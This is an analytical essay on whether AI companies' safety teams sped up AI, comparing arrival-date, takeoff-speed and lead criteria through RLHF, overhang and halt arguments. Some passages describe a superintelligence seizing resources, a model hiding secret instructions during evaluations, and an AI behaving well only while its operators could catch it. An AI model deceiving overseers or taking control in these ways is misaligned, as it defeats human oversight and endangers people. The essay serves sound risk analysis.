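# Did Safety Teams Speed Up AI? Judging by Arrival Date, Takeoff Speed or Who Leads

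## The dispute over safety teams and the pace of AI

Most companies that build the largest AI systems have a safety team, whose stated job is to make those systems safe or aligned with human intentions. Some of the people who most fear a catastrophe from AI think these teams have brought it closer. They argue that safety work makes AI a better product, and that revenue from better products funds faster progress. Others who share this fear, many of whom work on safety teams, answer that the speed-up is small or that the added safety justifies it.

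Conjecture, a company that works on alignment, argues in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities) should regard faster public progress towards it as clearly bad. It says they should also demand overwhelming evidence before making an exception. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen says he believes that much of the alignment staff at OpenAI and Anthropic has raised the odds of human extinction or something about as bad, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the funder Open Philanthropy to work at Anthropic, grants that Anthropic plays a part in worsening the race and making advanced AI arrive sooner. He still thinks the company is good for the world in expectation,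 though he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

The companies voice the fear too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes firms that have warned of extraordinary danger for years while their business grew. Fortune (2026) reported that when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned the public about the technology, two people who still worked there agreed with him.

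### How safety work can speed AI up

The most direct way safety work could speed up AI is by making the product easier to sell. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, observed that nobody would build nuclear bombs if they went off at random. A language model that insults its users or ignores their requests is likewise hard to sell. Work that fixes these faults wins over customers and investors, lets other firms build on the model, and makes governments more comfortable with it.

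The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of a model's outputs and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns from these choices to predict what people will rate highly, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that score well. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, developed the method with colleagues as a first step towards aligning stronger systems. In their 2017 experiments on Atari games and simulated robots, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT in 2022. Nielsen thinks it played a crucial part in that launch and in the race that followed. Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagree about how much of ChatGPT's success it explains.

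A successful product brings in money, which pays for computing power and staff for the next model. Worry about AI can also draw able people into the field without any product, and some of them end up making models more capable. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a training programme adds 200 newcomers, half of whom settle on each side. The number of people working on capabilities grows by 1%, and the number working on safety by 10%. A critic will point to the hundred extra people building more powerful systems, and a defender to safety's larger share of the field, and both are right about the numbers.

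Techniques also spread because safety researchers publish, and a competitor can use a published method without sharing its purpose. Conjecture illustrates this with chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. For a few years hardly anyone knew the trick outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon. Once it became public, companies began training models to reason this way by default, and capabilities rose. Users discovered this technique, not a safety team, so the case is evidence about the effects of publication but only weak evidence about how much safety teams have published that mattered. Researchers also carry what they know from one employer to the next, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

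Safety teams may also speed up AI by improving a company's reputation, which can bring in customers and recruits and make regulators more patient. Fortune notes that Anthropic has long presented itself as the more responsible of the leading companies. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the company used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Carlsmith concedes a version of this worry about his own move, since a safety-minded person who joins a company may signal more endorsement than he intends and lead outsiders to trust the company too much. Of the four routes, this is the hardest to measure. Khlaaf's remark is evidence that Anthropic has benefited from its reputation for safety, but not that this changed any date. Her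 own complaint is that the company focuses too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms.

### Compared with what, and whose effect

None of these routes gives the size of the effect, because that also depends on what would have happened without the safety team. The counterfactual effect of a team, person or technique is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Transformative AI is AI able to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and its arrival date is when it first exists. If it arrives at time T₁ with the team at work and would have arrived at T₀ without it, the team has shifted the date by T₁ − T₀, which is negative if the team made it arrive sooner. Nobody can observe T₀, so every figure in this debate depends on assumptions about what other people would have done.

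Christiano argues that others would have developed RLHF anyway, and that this became more certain as models became worth selling. Conjecture disagrees, arguing that markets become efficient only when many informed people compete hard, and that before ChatGPT there were few researchers at the cutting edge of machine learning and little commercial pressure on them. An idea that seems obvious to one researcher may not occur to anyone else for years. For more recent work, Will Rinehart (2026) gives a reason to favor Christiano's view in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, where he finds that pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Both claims can hold because they concern different periods. An alignment technique from 2017 may well have come years before a competitor would have bothered with it. In 2026, many companies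 have a commercial reason to look for a comparable technique, so the team that finds it first probably makes less difference.

Conjecture also argues that progress looks exponential in its early phase, so that a small push now has large consequences later. This is true of the level of capability, but it does not follow for the date. Let capability grow as C(t) = C₀eᵍᵗ, and let a new technique raise it at a stroke by a fraction a. The curve then crosses any fixed threshold earlier by

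ln(1 + a) / g,

however far away the threshold lies. If capability doubles every six months and the technique adds 10%, the shift is about 25 days. The gap in capability widens every year after that, and the gap in dates stays at 25 days. For the shift to grow with distance, the technique must raise the growth rate g as well, which it might do by bringing in investment. A lasting 1% increase in g brings a threshold ten years away about five weeks closer, and one twenty years away about ten weeks closer. Much therefore turns on whether a piece of safety work gave a single boost or changed how much money and effort went into AI from then on.

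The answer also depends on which teams one imagines removing. Suppose that teams at two rival companies are about to finish the same technique, one of them a month ahead, and that nobody else would manage it for two years. Removing the first team would delay the technique by a month, and removing the second would not delay it at all, but removing both would delay it by two years. Each team could therefore accurately report an effect of a month or less, although their combined effect is twenty-four months. Conjecture has this sort of problem in mind when it warns that small accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher excused their own.

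Published estimates use different units and cover different work, so they can differ widely without disagreeing about the facts. Christiano's guess of a few days covers his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020. Habryka's much larger figure, in dollars of extra investment, is for ChatGPT as a whole. Guesses that run to years usually concern the existence of OpenAI, or everything that the wider community of people worried about AI has done since the 2000s. Nielsen judges alignment staff at two companies harshly but gives no number.

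It is also unclear whether a safety team can be judged separately from its company. Anthropic's stated view in 2023 was that safety research should be done on the most capable, or frontier, models. The forum post *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* blames that view for contributing to the most dangerous part of the race. If good safety research does need frontier models, then someone has to build them, and an account of the team that leaves out the company's models understates the downside. Carlsmith does not treat Anthropic's overall effect as decisive in whether he should work there, provided that his own presence helps, and he knows safety researchers whose work he thinks right inside companies he trusts much less. That test is sensible for someone weighing a job offer, but inadequate for a funder deciding whether such a company should exist.

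### Three numbers and three criteria

People who agreed on the unit and on what would have happened without it could still disagree about whether the change was for the better. An estimate describes what changed, while a criterion is the quantity used to judge whether the change is good or bad. Much of the argument over safety teams confuses the two, treating "it sped AI up" as both a finding and a verdict.

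The estimate involves more than a date, so it helps to define four terms. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having large effects to being far more capable than people. It is slow if it takes years and fast if it takes weeks or months. Late time, which many writers call "crunch time", is the period when AI systems are already close to dangerous. Whether it has begun is debatable. In September 2026, Axios described AI as beginning to accelerate its own development and reported OpenAI's claim to have built an "automated research intern". An overhang is unused room for rapid progress, such as spare computing power or abilities that nobody has yet drawn out of existing models. Capabilities can jump when someone uses an overhang, so overhangs can affect the speed of takeoff. A lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of the next.

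Not all writers on the subject use the same threshold. Conjecture's deadline is the arrival of the first "lethal" AGI, while Nielsen writes about superintelligence, a system that outperforms people in most domains. The arrival dates of these systems could shift by different amounts.

With these terms, an effect takes the form of three numbers. The figures below are invented.

| | Without the team | With the team | Effect |
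|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of transformative AI | January 2035 | October 2034 | 3 months earlier |
| Late time | 24 months | 26 months | 2 months more |
| Lead of the most careful developer | 6 months | 5 months | 1 month less |

People who agree that the team's effect, in short form, is (−3, +2, −1) can still disagree about whether it did good or harm. Someone who judges by arrival date looks at the first number and sees harm, because AI arrives earlier. Someone who judges by takeoff speed looks at the second and sees a benefit, because a slower final stretch leaves more late time. Someone who judges by who leads looks at the third, asks whether the developer in front is likely to take care, and sees harm.

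In 2023 Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher on AI strategy, listed about twenty variables that matter in efforts to slow AI. The list has separate entries for the total time before powerful AI, the amount of crunch time, and the position of safer companies relative to the rest. He thought that later arrival would reduce risk if all else stayed equal, but much of his list concerns the other things that would change. For instance, persuading companies to spend less on computing power today might lead them to raise spending faster afterwards, which would slow AI now and speed it up near the end. A measure that held back only the more cautious companies could delay AI and still leave the world worse off.

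Stein-Perlman's other entries cover effects that the three measures miss. Slower progress gives companies and governments more time to take the risk seriously. It also leaves more time for people to misuse existing AI, and for wars and other dangers unrelated to AI. He acknowledged that his variables overlap and that neither takeoff speed nor overhang has an agreed definition.

Safety research can affect who leads even while it slows AI down. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a 2026 forum post, gives an example ("p doom" is the field's slang for the probability of catastrophe). Researchers show that more safeguards are necessary, but no law requires them. Cautious companies adopt them and lose time to tests and retraining, reckless ones carry on, and investment goes to whoever is ahead. The post describes the step from higher safety standards to slower progress as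 perhaps the weakest in its argument, and that step is hard to reconcile with RLHF, a safety technique that made the product better. If the step holds, though, a safety team could do harm without making transformative AI arrive any sooner.

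## Judging by when transformative AI arrives

The simplest way to judge a safety team is by arrival date, counting its work as harmful to the extent that it makes transformative AI arrive sooner. A team that moves the date from January 2035 to October 2034 has done three months' worth of harm, regardless of its effect on takeoff speed or the order of the companies. People who judge this way can still care about other effects, but they think a safety team can't make up for the lost time, because some research and some political work take years and can't be rushed later.

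### Work that needs years in sequence

In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research nonprofit, illustrates the research argument with numbers. In his example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can split 900 of those into five-year pieces and work on them all at once, so 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 person-years form four lines of work, each of which takes 25 years however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away and a technique brings it two years closer, the remaining 24 years are too few to finish those four lines. Alignment then fails, even if the same technique completed all 900 of the divisible person-years.

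This is why Soares rejects a common defence of safety work, that it advances alignment more than capabilities. He thinks the people who offer it are using up scarce time for research that must be done in sequence, in exchange for more of the plentiful work that many people can do at once. He puts most observation of how current models behave in the second category. The search for the right concepts belongs in the first, and he compares it to Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, each of which he thinks needed somebody to withdraw and think for years. Sometimes a field must also wait for a new generation, trained on the old ideas but young enough to replace them.

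In the toy model, safety research succeeds only if AGI is at least 25 years away. Losing two years makes the research fail if AGI is 26 years away. It does no harm if AGI is 40 years away, or if it is 15 years away, because then the research would have failed anyway. Since nobody knows when AGI will arrive, the harm from a speed-up is the chance that it moves AGI's arrival to before the 25-year mark. If the chance of AGI is 4% in each year around that mark, a two-year speed-up adds 8 percentage points to the risk of failure, a three-month speed-up adds 1 point, and a 25-day speed-up adds about 0.3 points.

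Readers of Soares's post questioned how much of alignment fits this picture. One noted that his examples all come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering often speeds up when more people join, as it does in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because researchers cannot say what a solution would involve even in principle. Another reader asked whether AGI also depends on a chain of steps that must come in order. If it does, and a safety team speeds up only the work that can be split among people, the arrival date may hardly move. This question matters a good deal for judging actual teams, and it cannot be settled from Soares's numbers.

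MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty on superintelligence describes a series of political steps by which the United States and China might reach an agreement. They would start with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin to track its own chips. They would then open secure channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after these steps, and other countries would join later. MIRI thinks a crisis could speed this up, but it does not expect governments to jump straight to the final text.

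Earlier progress also weakens the same treaty. The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, but by 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that many. Better algorithms let developers do more with each operation, so the draft also restricts research into more efficient training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) write that they believe their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective and the political will does not yet exist. So a safety team that made training more efficient would do harm by weakening the treaty, even if it did not delay negotiations.

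Others want the delay but don't go as far as MIRI. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, has called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the proposal's six authors, told Axios that delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence raises. That would leave 14 years from 2026, which is ample time for a treaty but too little for a line of research that takes 25 years.

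### The case for a halt

In MIRI's version of the argument, takeoff speed and who leads hardly matter. MIRI's *The Problem*, published in 2025, starts from the fact that developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece. Training rewards outputs that look right, and MIRI argues that this gives developers no reliable way to put a particular goal into a system or to check which goal it has. MIRI also argues that RLHF stops working once a system proposes plans that people are not clever enough to judge.

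Testing does not fill the gap. Good behaviour in the laboratory, where a system cannot seize power, is weak evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity. Nobody would survive the first conclusive test to repeat it. MIRI expects a superintelligence with the wrong goals to take control of the resources people depend on and to win any conflict over them. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon.

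On the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Soares argue that a slower takeoff would not help much (*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*). Some people had hoped that fast progress now would mean the most capable systems always needed so much computing power that nobody could suddenly run thousands of them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system that needed much of the world's hardware might find better algorithms and chip designs, after which the same hardware could run a thousand faster minds. They add that if the hardware is needed for training, all of it becomes free to run copies when training ends. Even a smooth takeoff, they argue, would only give people more systems that nobody knows how to align.

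A more careful builder would not help either, because good intentions do not make up for the missing science. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the same site, compares AI researchers unfavourably with the operators of Chernobyl, who at least had a well-understood reactor and a safety manual, even though they ignored it. MIRI adds that a careful company that discovers danger and stops does nothing to restrain the others.

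The remaining option is a long delay. MIRI thinks that alignment could take several generations of researchers. It doubts that money could shorten this much, because a crash programme would need leaders who can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one, and there are too few of them. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's Technical Governance Team compares four futures: an international halt, a race led by the US government, private development under light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. The team rates the risk of losing control of AI as low only under the halt. It also says that a halt is hard to carry out, postpones the benefits of AI, and carries a moderate risk of locking in a bad political order.

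The halt advocates' conclusion depends mostly on their confidence that nobody can align a superintelligence soon, and it follows if that premise is close to absolute. Suppose the chance of survival is 2% when a reckless company builds superintelligence in a fast takeoff, and 3% when a careful one builds it in a slow takeoff. Then takeoff speed and leadership together can add at most one percentage point, while a successful halt could add dozens. But if the chance is 40% with the careful company and the slow takeoff, both of the other criteria matter again, and a small delay would not be worth sacrificing either.

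If alignment needs decades, and MIRI is right that it would be moderately surprising for superintelligence to still be two decades away, the research was going to run out of time whether or not a safety team brought AI forward by three months. In Soares's toy model, losing those months does no harm. The loss matters mainly if governments could have used the time to agree to a halt. MIRI began seeking an international halt in 2023, after growing more pessimistic that technical research would succeed in time without one.

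On that view, a safety team should be judged mainly by whether it makes a halt more or less likely. MIRI warns that AI will become harder to shut down as the economy comes to depend on it, and safety work that makes products more useful adds to that dependence. MIRI also suspects that companies often use their alignment efforts as cover to avoid regulation. Yet some of its evidence comes from the same companies. *The Problem* cites an experiment at Anthropic in which a model kept secret instructions hidden during evaluations, and OpenAI's admission in 2023 that existing alignment methods would not scale to superintelligence. If a halt ever comes, findings like these will probably be part of the reason, so even a strict halt advocate has reason to give safety teams some credit.

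### Whether a small early step grows

The harm a speed-up does also depends on whether the speed-up grows with time. Conjecture claimed that it does, and illustrated this with a graph on which a small early gain made AI capability reach the line marking the first "lethal" AGI much sooner. Readers objected that with exponential growth, an early gain brings every later date forward by the same amount.

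To illustrate their reply, suppose capability doubles every year and the dangerous level is 1,024 times today's. That is ten doublings, so the danger is ten years away. A discovery that doubles capability overnight leaves nine doublings, or nine years. If the dangerous level is instead about a million times today's, the same discovery moves it from 20 years away to 19. In general, a jump worth x months of progress brings every later milestone only x months closer.

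The critics also pointed out that the "small" gain in Conjecture's graph was huge, because it brought catastrophe closer by between a third and a half of the time remaining. With ten years left and yearly doublings, that would take a single jump of between 10 and 32 times. The graph's author answered that it was only meant to illustrate compounding, and gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which, growing at 20% a year, is worth far more than $2 billion a decade later. It would be worth about $12 billion. But if the other $20 billion in the field also grows at 20%, the discovery keeps spending about six months ahead of schedule from the first year to the tenth.

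The critics' rule also applies to growth that isn't exponential. Whenever the speed of progress depends only on how capable AI already is, a jump in capability moves the field ahead on the same path and saves the time it would have taken to get there. The number of months a given improvement saves can vary, however. Under hyperbolic growth, capability grows at a rate proportional to its square, so progress is slow at first and then shoots upwards within a finite time. A 10% gain in capability brings that moment closer by one eleventh of the time remaining, so an early gain saves much more time than a late one. A lasting increase in the growth rate also has more effect the earlier it comes.

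| Growth model and improvement | Made 22 years before the threshold | Made 11 years before |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling yearly; one-off 10% gain | 50 days sooner | 50 days sooner |
| Hyperbolic; one-off 10% gain | 2 years sooner | 1 year sooner |
| Exponential; growth rate 1% higher from then on | 80 days sooner | 40 days sooner |

So Conjecture's claim could be true even though its graph does not support it. The feedback loop that MIRI describes, in which AI systems improve AI systems, is one reason to expect something like hyperbolic growth, but a weaker reason to apply that model to safety work from before 2022, when people did nearly all the research. If that earlier work sped up AI, it more plausibly did so through a lasting rise in investment.

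Other models make the effect smaller. Suppose algorithms double capability every year and hardware doubles it every two years. A team that adds a year's worth of algorithmic progress then brings the threshold only eight months closer, because its work does not speed up hardware. Conjecture also notes that progress in any one direction tends to follow an S-curve, which looks exponential until it flattens. If the present approach flattened out below the dangerous level and the next approach drew little from it, early gains would not change the date.

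### Guesses in months and years

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated the speed-up in a 2023 forum discussion of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which had given the funder a board seat. He thought the money mattered little compared with the work of staff who had come to OpenAI through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, or out of concern for the long-term future. He guessed that these people had brought AI forward by six months to three years, and said he tended to think the effect was larger than others he talked to did.

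Greenblatt gave no calculation. His figure also includes people who worked on capabilities, so it is closer to an upper limit on the effect of OpenAI's safety team than an estimate of it. With the hypothetical 4% chance per year used above, his range would add between 2 and 12 percentage points to the risk of failure, so the harm could be anywhere from modest to terrible. Another participant felt that speeding up the race by 0.1%, or less than four days over ten years, would outweigh making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, but he admitted that a decent counterargument could reverse his view.

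*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, a 2023 post by the team that ran a shared workspace in Berkeley for people working on AI risk, makes a wider guess about everyone who worried about AI early on. The team closed the workspace partly because they believed that ideas about alignment, and the communities around them, had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with a large effect on when AGI would arrive. A reader asked whether "large" meant 6 to 48 months or more than a decade. One reply gave only about a 3% chance to more than a decade. Another commenter put the expected speed-up at around five years, and a third had assumed that people were thinking of 10 to 40 years.

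The reader who raised the question gave the most explicit reasoning. He granted that the community may have started the pursuit of AGI ten years early. But he argued that video games and other industries would have kept making chips faster and cheaper anyway, and that somebody would eventually have tried training large models on them. Progress would then have been very quick because the hardware already existed. He therefore expected the world without the community to reach AGI less than four years after ours, unless progress depended on many conceptual insights that had to come in order. He also thought that world would care even less about safety, and he was not confident that the exchange was bad.

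Even the community's part in founding the companies is uncertain. One critic accepted it for Anthropic but wanted more evidence for OpenAI and DeepMind, since the fact that future founders talked at conferences does not show that the companies would not otherwise exist. The estimates of a few years are informal guesses from people who know one another and share many assumptions, so their rough agreement is weak evidence. They make it reasonable to take an effect of years seriously for the community as a whole, but they are no reason to attribute anything like that to one team. The lowest published guesses about RLHF are measured in days.

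### Thresholds, idle years and catching up

All of these figures are based on a single arrival date. Christiano has written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world sooner. Yudkowsky objected that "sooner" here means sooner relative to superintelligence, whose date also depends on how AI develops. Judgments about safety teams are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose that safety work makes AI useful enough to transform the economy in 2033 instead of 2034, but the extra tests it calls for delay superintelligence from 2036 to 2037. Whether the team sped AI up depends on which date we use.

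Conjecture's red line marks the first system that could cause the catastrophe. The date of that system could serve as the arrival date, but nobody knows where the line is. Conjecture acknowledges this with a second picture, in which every advance made without a solution to alignment is a roll of dice that are more heavily loaded each time. This picture needs no single threshold. A speed-up doesn't change the number of rolls it takes to reach a given level of capability, but more of them happen before researchers solve alignment. Arrival date therefore still works as a criterion, but the harm from losing a month depends on how dangerous that month's systems are.

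Another objection is that extra years may be wasted. The forum post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* imagines developers running 10,000 copies of the best and most trustworthy human researchers at ten times human speed. In a few months, these copies could do far more than the field has done so far, so an early year of human work would count for little. But in Soares's toy model, some work can be divided into pieces that take five years each, while other lines of research take 25 years. At ten times human speed, the copies would finish the divisible work in six months but would still need two and a half years for the rest. People dispute whether the final stretch will last that long and how many early years one such late year is worth, though Christiano thinks it is worth many.

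MIRI replies that nobody should hand alignment research to unaligned systems. The post answers that the first systems given this work would face much the same problem people face now, since they would only have to align a slightly more capable successor. Neither side has shown that it is right, and the value of early time depends heavily on which one is.

Among halt advocates, MIRI would use the time for stronger international coordination, more resilient infrastructure and research into safe design. A reader of Soares's post added enhancing human intelligence, which he thought could produce far more capable adult researchers in about 30 years, and which extra staff could not speed up. But MIRI has stopped supporting agent foundations, the theoretical research that Soares thought most needed years of sequential work, because it has lost hope in that research. It still sponsors some other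 alignment work. The value of delay depends on how people would use it, and MIRI's decision suggests they might not use it for the research that Soares thought needed it most.

The field can also make up for a delay. If a pause puts it 12 months behind and progress then runs at one and a half times its normal speed, the field catches up in 24 months, and every later milestone arrives on its original date. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* describes how this might happen. If developers stop improving software while hardware and investment continue to grow, they build up an overhang that lets more AI researchers run at once when takeoff begins. In the model, such a pause could greatly raise the maximum speed of takeoff if transformative AI is already close.

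Conjecture answers that using up an overhang is the same as discovering capabilities faster, so it also brings the date closer. Conjecture demands overwhelming evidence here too, partly because money and prestige already favour capabilities work and partly because a single group can go ahead without anyone else's consent. Critics thought this ignored the benefit of a smaller jump later, and doubted that those incentives sway alignment researchers much when their peers disapprove of capabilities work. One participant in the exchange suggested a stricter test, which very little commercial work would pass: using up an overhang is clearly good only if somebody would almost certainly do it later anyway, and if doing it now attracts no new investment and leads to no new insights.

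MIRI's draft treaty deals with catching up by restricting chip production and research into better chips and algorithms, as well as training runs. A country must give 12 months' notice before leaving, and during that time the others may act to ensure that it does not keep the means to build superintelligence. A company that quietly holds back a technique has no such protection against its rivals, so any delay it gains may last only until one of them finds the technique.

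## Judging by how fast the takeoff is

People who judge by takeoff speed approve of a safety team's work if it lengthens the period when AI is powerful but still controllable, even if the work also brings transformative AI closer. They expect the most useful safety work to happen once dangerous systems, or similar ones, exist for researchers to study and governments to react to.

That period can be lengthened by starting it sooner or ending it later. Suppose that AI would become powerful in January 2032 and escape human control in January 2033. A technique that makes AI powerful six months sooner, without changing the later date, raises late time from 12 months to 18. A treaty that delays the loss of control by six months, without changing the earlier date, also raises it to 18. Judged by takeoff speed alone, the technique and the treaty are equally good. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,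 has argued for something like the technique, and the AI Futures Project has proposed such a treaty.

### How to measure a takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff in 2014 as the time from AGI to superintelligence. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, objects that both terms are imprecise. She notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to use the term for a less powerful system, which makes the takeoff they forecast look longer. Two forecasters might agree about every system built from 2027 until superintelligence arrives in 2033. One would still report a six-year takeoff because he calls the 2027 system AGI, while the other would report a one-year takeoff because she reserves the term for a system built in 2032.

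Cotra would rather look at physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. She imagines that by mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields. On the fast view, AI that improves AI becomes unimaginably superhuman within months, while the physical world hardly changes. That AI then needs months at most to produce technology that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback from AI improving AI only becomes strong once machines can also make the hardware it runs on, so the same change takes years and people see it coming. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect no takeoff at all.

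In 2018, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today.

Christiano later wanted evidence that would come sooner, so he looked at how much AI earns before growth becomes explosive. In a slow takeoff, it would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year by then. A fast takeoff could begin at almost any annual revenue from $10 million, earned by ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion. If it is equally likely to begin in each of the six tenfold steps in that range, revenue of $1 billion, Christiano's guess for 2023, rules out two of them and should multiply the odds of a slow takeoff by 1.5. Revenue of $100 billion would multiply the odds by three. A researcher who expected a fast takeoff replied that revenue can't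 be predicted from his view, just as the half-life of tritium can't be predicted from the conservation of energy. He thought language models might matter as much as the internet without being early versions of the AI he worried about. Christiano answered that if such systems transform the world first, the takeoff is slow, whatever people call AGI.

| Measure | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
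| Time from AGI to superintelligence | Years | Weeks or months |
| World output | Doubles in four years before it doubles in one | No four-year doubling comes first |
| Yearly AI revenue before explosive growth | Tens of trillions of dollars | $10 million to $10 trillion |
| Physical technology once AI automates science | Unrecognisable within years | Centuries of progress within months or days |

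The same future can be a fast takeoff by one measure and a slow one by another. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of comments and conversation, Yudkowsky says he expects economic growth to stay near 5% a year until everyone dies. He expects useful AI to exist before then, but thinks regulation and reluctance will keep most of it out of the economy. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would change little, because design is no longer what delays vaccines. By the economic measure, this would be an extremely fast takeoff, even if AI were close to dangerous for years before everyone died.

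Yudkowsky's complaint that Christiano's word "sooner" was "disingenuous" also matters for judging safety teams. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later than Yudkowsky does, counting from the present. Christiano's phrase compares two forecasts, so it is no reason to think that bringing the first large effects forward will slow down what follows.

### Altman's four quadrants

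In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman divided possible futures into four quadrants by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI think the safest quadrant is "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". He thought that an early AGI would make coordination easier and leave less spare computing power for a fast takeoff, and that a slow takeoff would give people time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

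*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 LessWrong post, expands these few lines into a full argument. Its two authors did not work at OpenAI, had not spoken to its leaders and were not fully persuaded by the argument. They wanted to state the best version of a view that, true or not, was likely to guide one of the leading companies. They assumed that Altman meant a continuous takeoff, without sudden jumps in capability.

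The authors concede that a late AGI with a slow takeoff would be safer still, because people would have just as much late time and more years to prepare. Their claim is that a late AGI makes a slow takeoff less likely. Some invented chances of survival show how that could be enough:

| | Survival if takeoff is slow | Survival if takeoff is fast | Chance that takeoff is slow | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
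| AGI soon | 60% | 25% | 70% | 49.5% |
| AGI late | 70% | 30% | 40% | 46% |

An early AGI gives better overall odds of survival, even though a late one is safer whether takeoff is fast or slow. But this result is fragile. If the chance of a slow takeoff after a late AGI were 50% instead of 40%, the overall chance of survival with a late AGI would be 50%, higher than with an early one.

If the argument is right, a leading company should do some things that sound reckless. It should use up any overhang it finds, even though this brings AGI closer. It should also often release powerful systems, because if it holds them back, someone else may just release something similar later, in a bigger jump. A safety team that gets more ability out of existing models would be doing good, though someone who judges by arrival date would condemn the same work.

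### Time to react or time to race

One argument for a slow takeoff is that it gives people more time to react. Governments can respond to what they see, and rivals can reach agreements once the danger is clear. If progress is also continuous, no system far exceeds what its predecessor's safeguards can handle. Researchers can then use each generation to help align the next, such as using GPT-5 to align GPT-6, the post's example.

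Yudkowsky doubts that the earlier systems would teach people what they need to know. An AI that can hide only 95% of what its actions mean has a reason to behave well, because its operators would catch it misbehaving, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything. Its behaviour then changes abruptly, even though its capability may have risen smoothly. Before that point, he expects operators to see the system avoiding things they think are bad and to congratulate themselves on how well it has turned out. He also doubts that governments would use the time well, and points to Covid, which came in fairly predictable waves without prompting a scramble to build more vaccine factories.

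A slow takeoff also gives companies longer to compete. One commenter on a forum post about Altman's claim ranked long timelines with a fast takeoff as the safest combination, whereas Altman chose short timelines with a slow takeoff. The commenter thought most of the risk came from the unsolved technical problem and from commercial pressure to deploy unsafe models. More years before AGI would help with the technical problem, and a fast takeoff would leave companies less time to act on that pressure. The commenter held this view tentatively and agreed that a slow takeoff allows more trial and error.

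Another reader replied that warnings during a slow takeoff could improve governance and so reduce the pressure to rush, and that an early AGI would give Chinese companies less chance to catch up. The commenter did not expect better governance to outweigh the extra competition, and worried more about the race among American companies, because they seemed to have a much longer lead over China than over one another. Both agreed that the answer depends on when AGI would otherwise arrive, with China mattering a great deal if that is in 30 years and not much if it is in 10. They also agreed that slowing AI just before it becomes dangerous is worth much more than slowing it earlier.

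The LessWrong post also acknowledges the problem of competition. A slow takeoff probably involves more developers and spreads powerful models more widely than a sudden leap by one company would. The post says an early AGI would partly make up for this by keeping the leading developers few, Western and fairly cautious. The claim that a slow takeoff is safer therefore depends on the claim that an early AGI is better, and the two cannot be judged separately.

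### Overhang and coordination

The overhang argument holds that waiting makes the later takeoff faster. Chips improve every year, whether or not anybody trains large models on them. If a dollar buys twice as much computing power every two years, a company that waits ten years gets 32 times as much for the same budget, and can skip many of the intermediate systems that people might have learned from. A company that spends early soon reaches the limit of the available chips and has to wait for new ones before each later step. The LessWrong post adds that a ban on large training runs would create an overhang directly.

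Christiano illustrates this by imagining that people had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more researchers and a larger number of worse computers. He thinks this would have reduced risk on balance. Further progress would have required spending on a scale that was hard to reach and easy to regulate, and AI would already have been using much more of the world's hardware. A later intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, might then have been several times slower.

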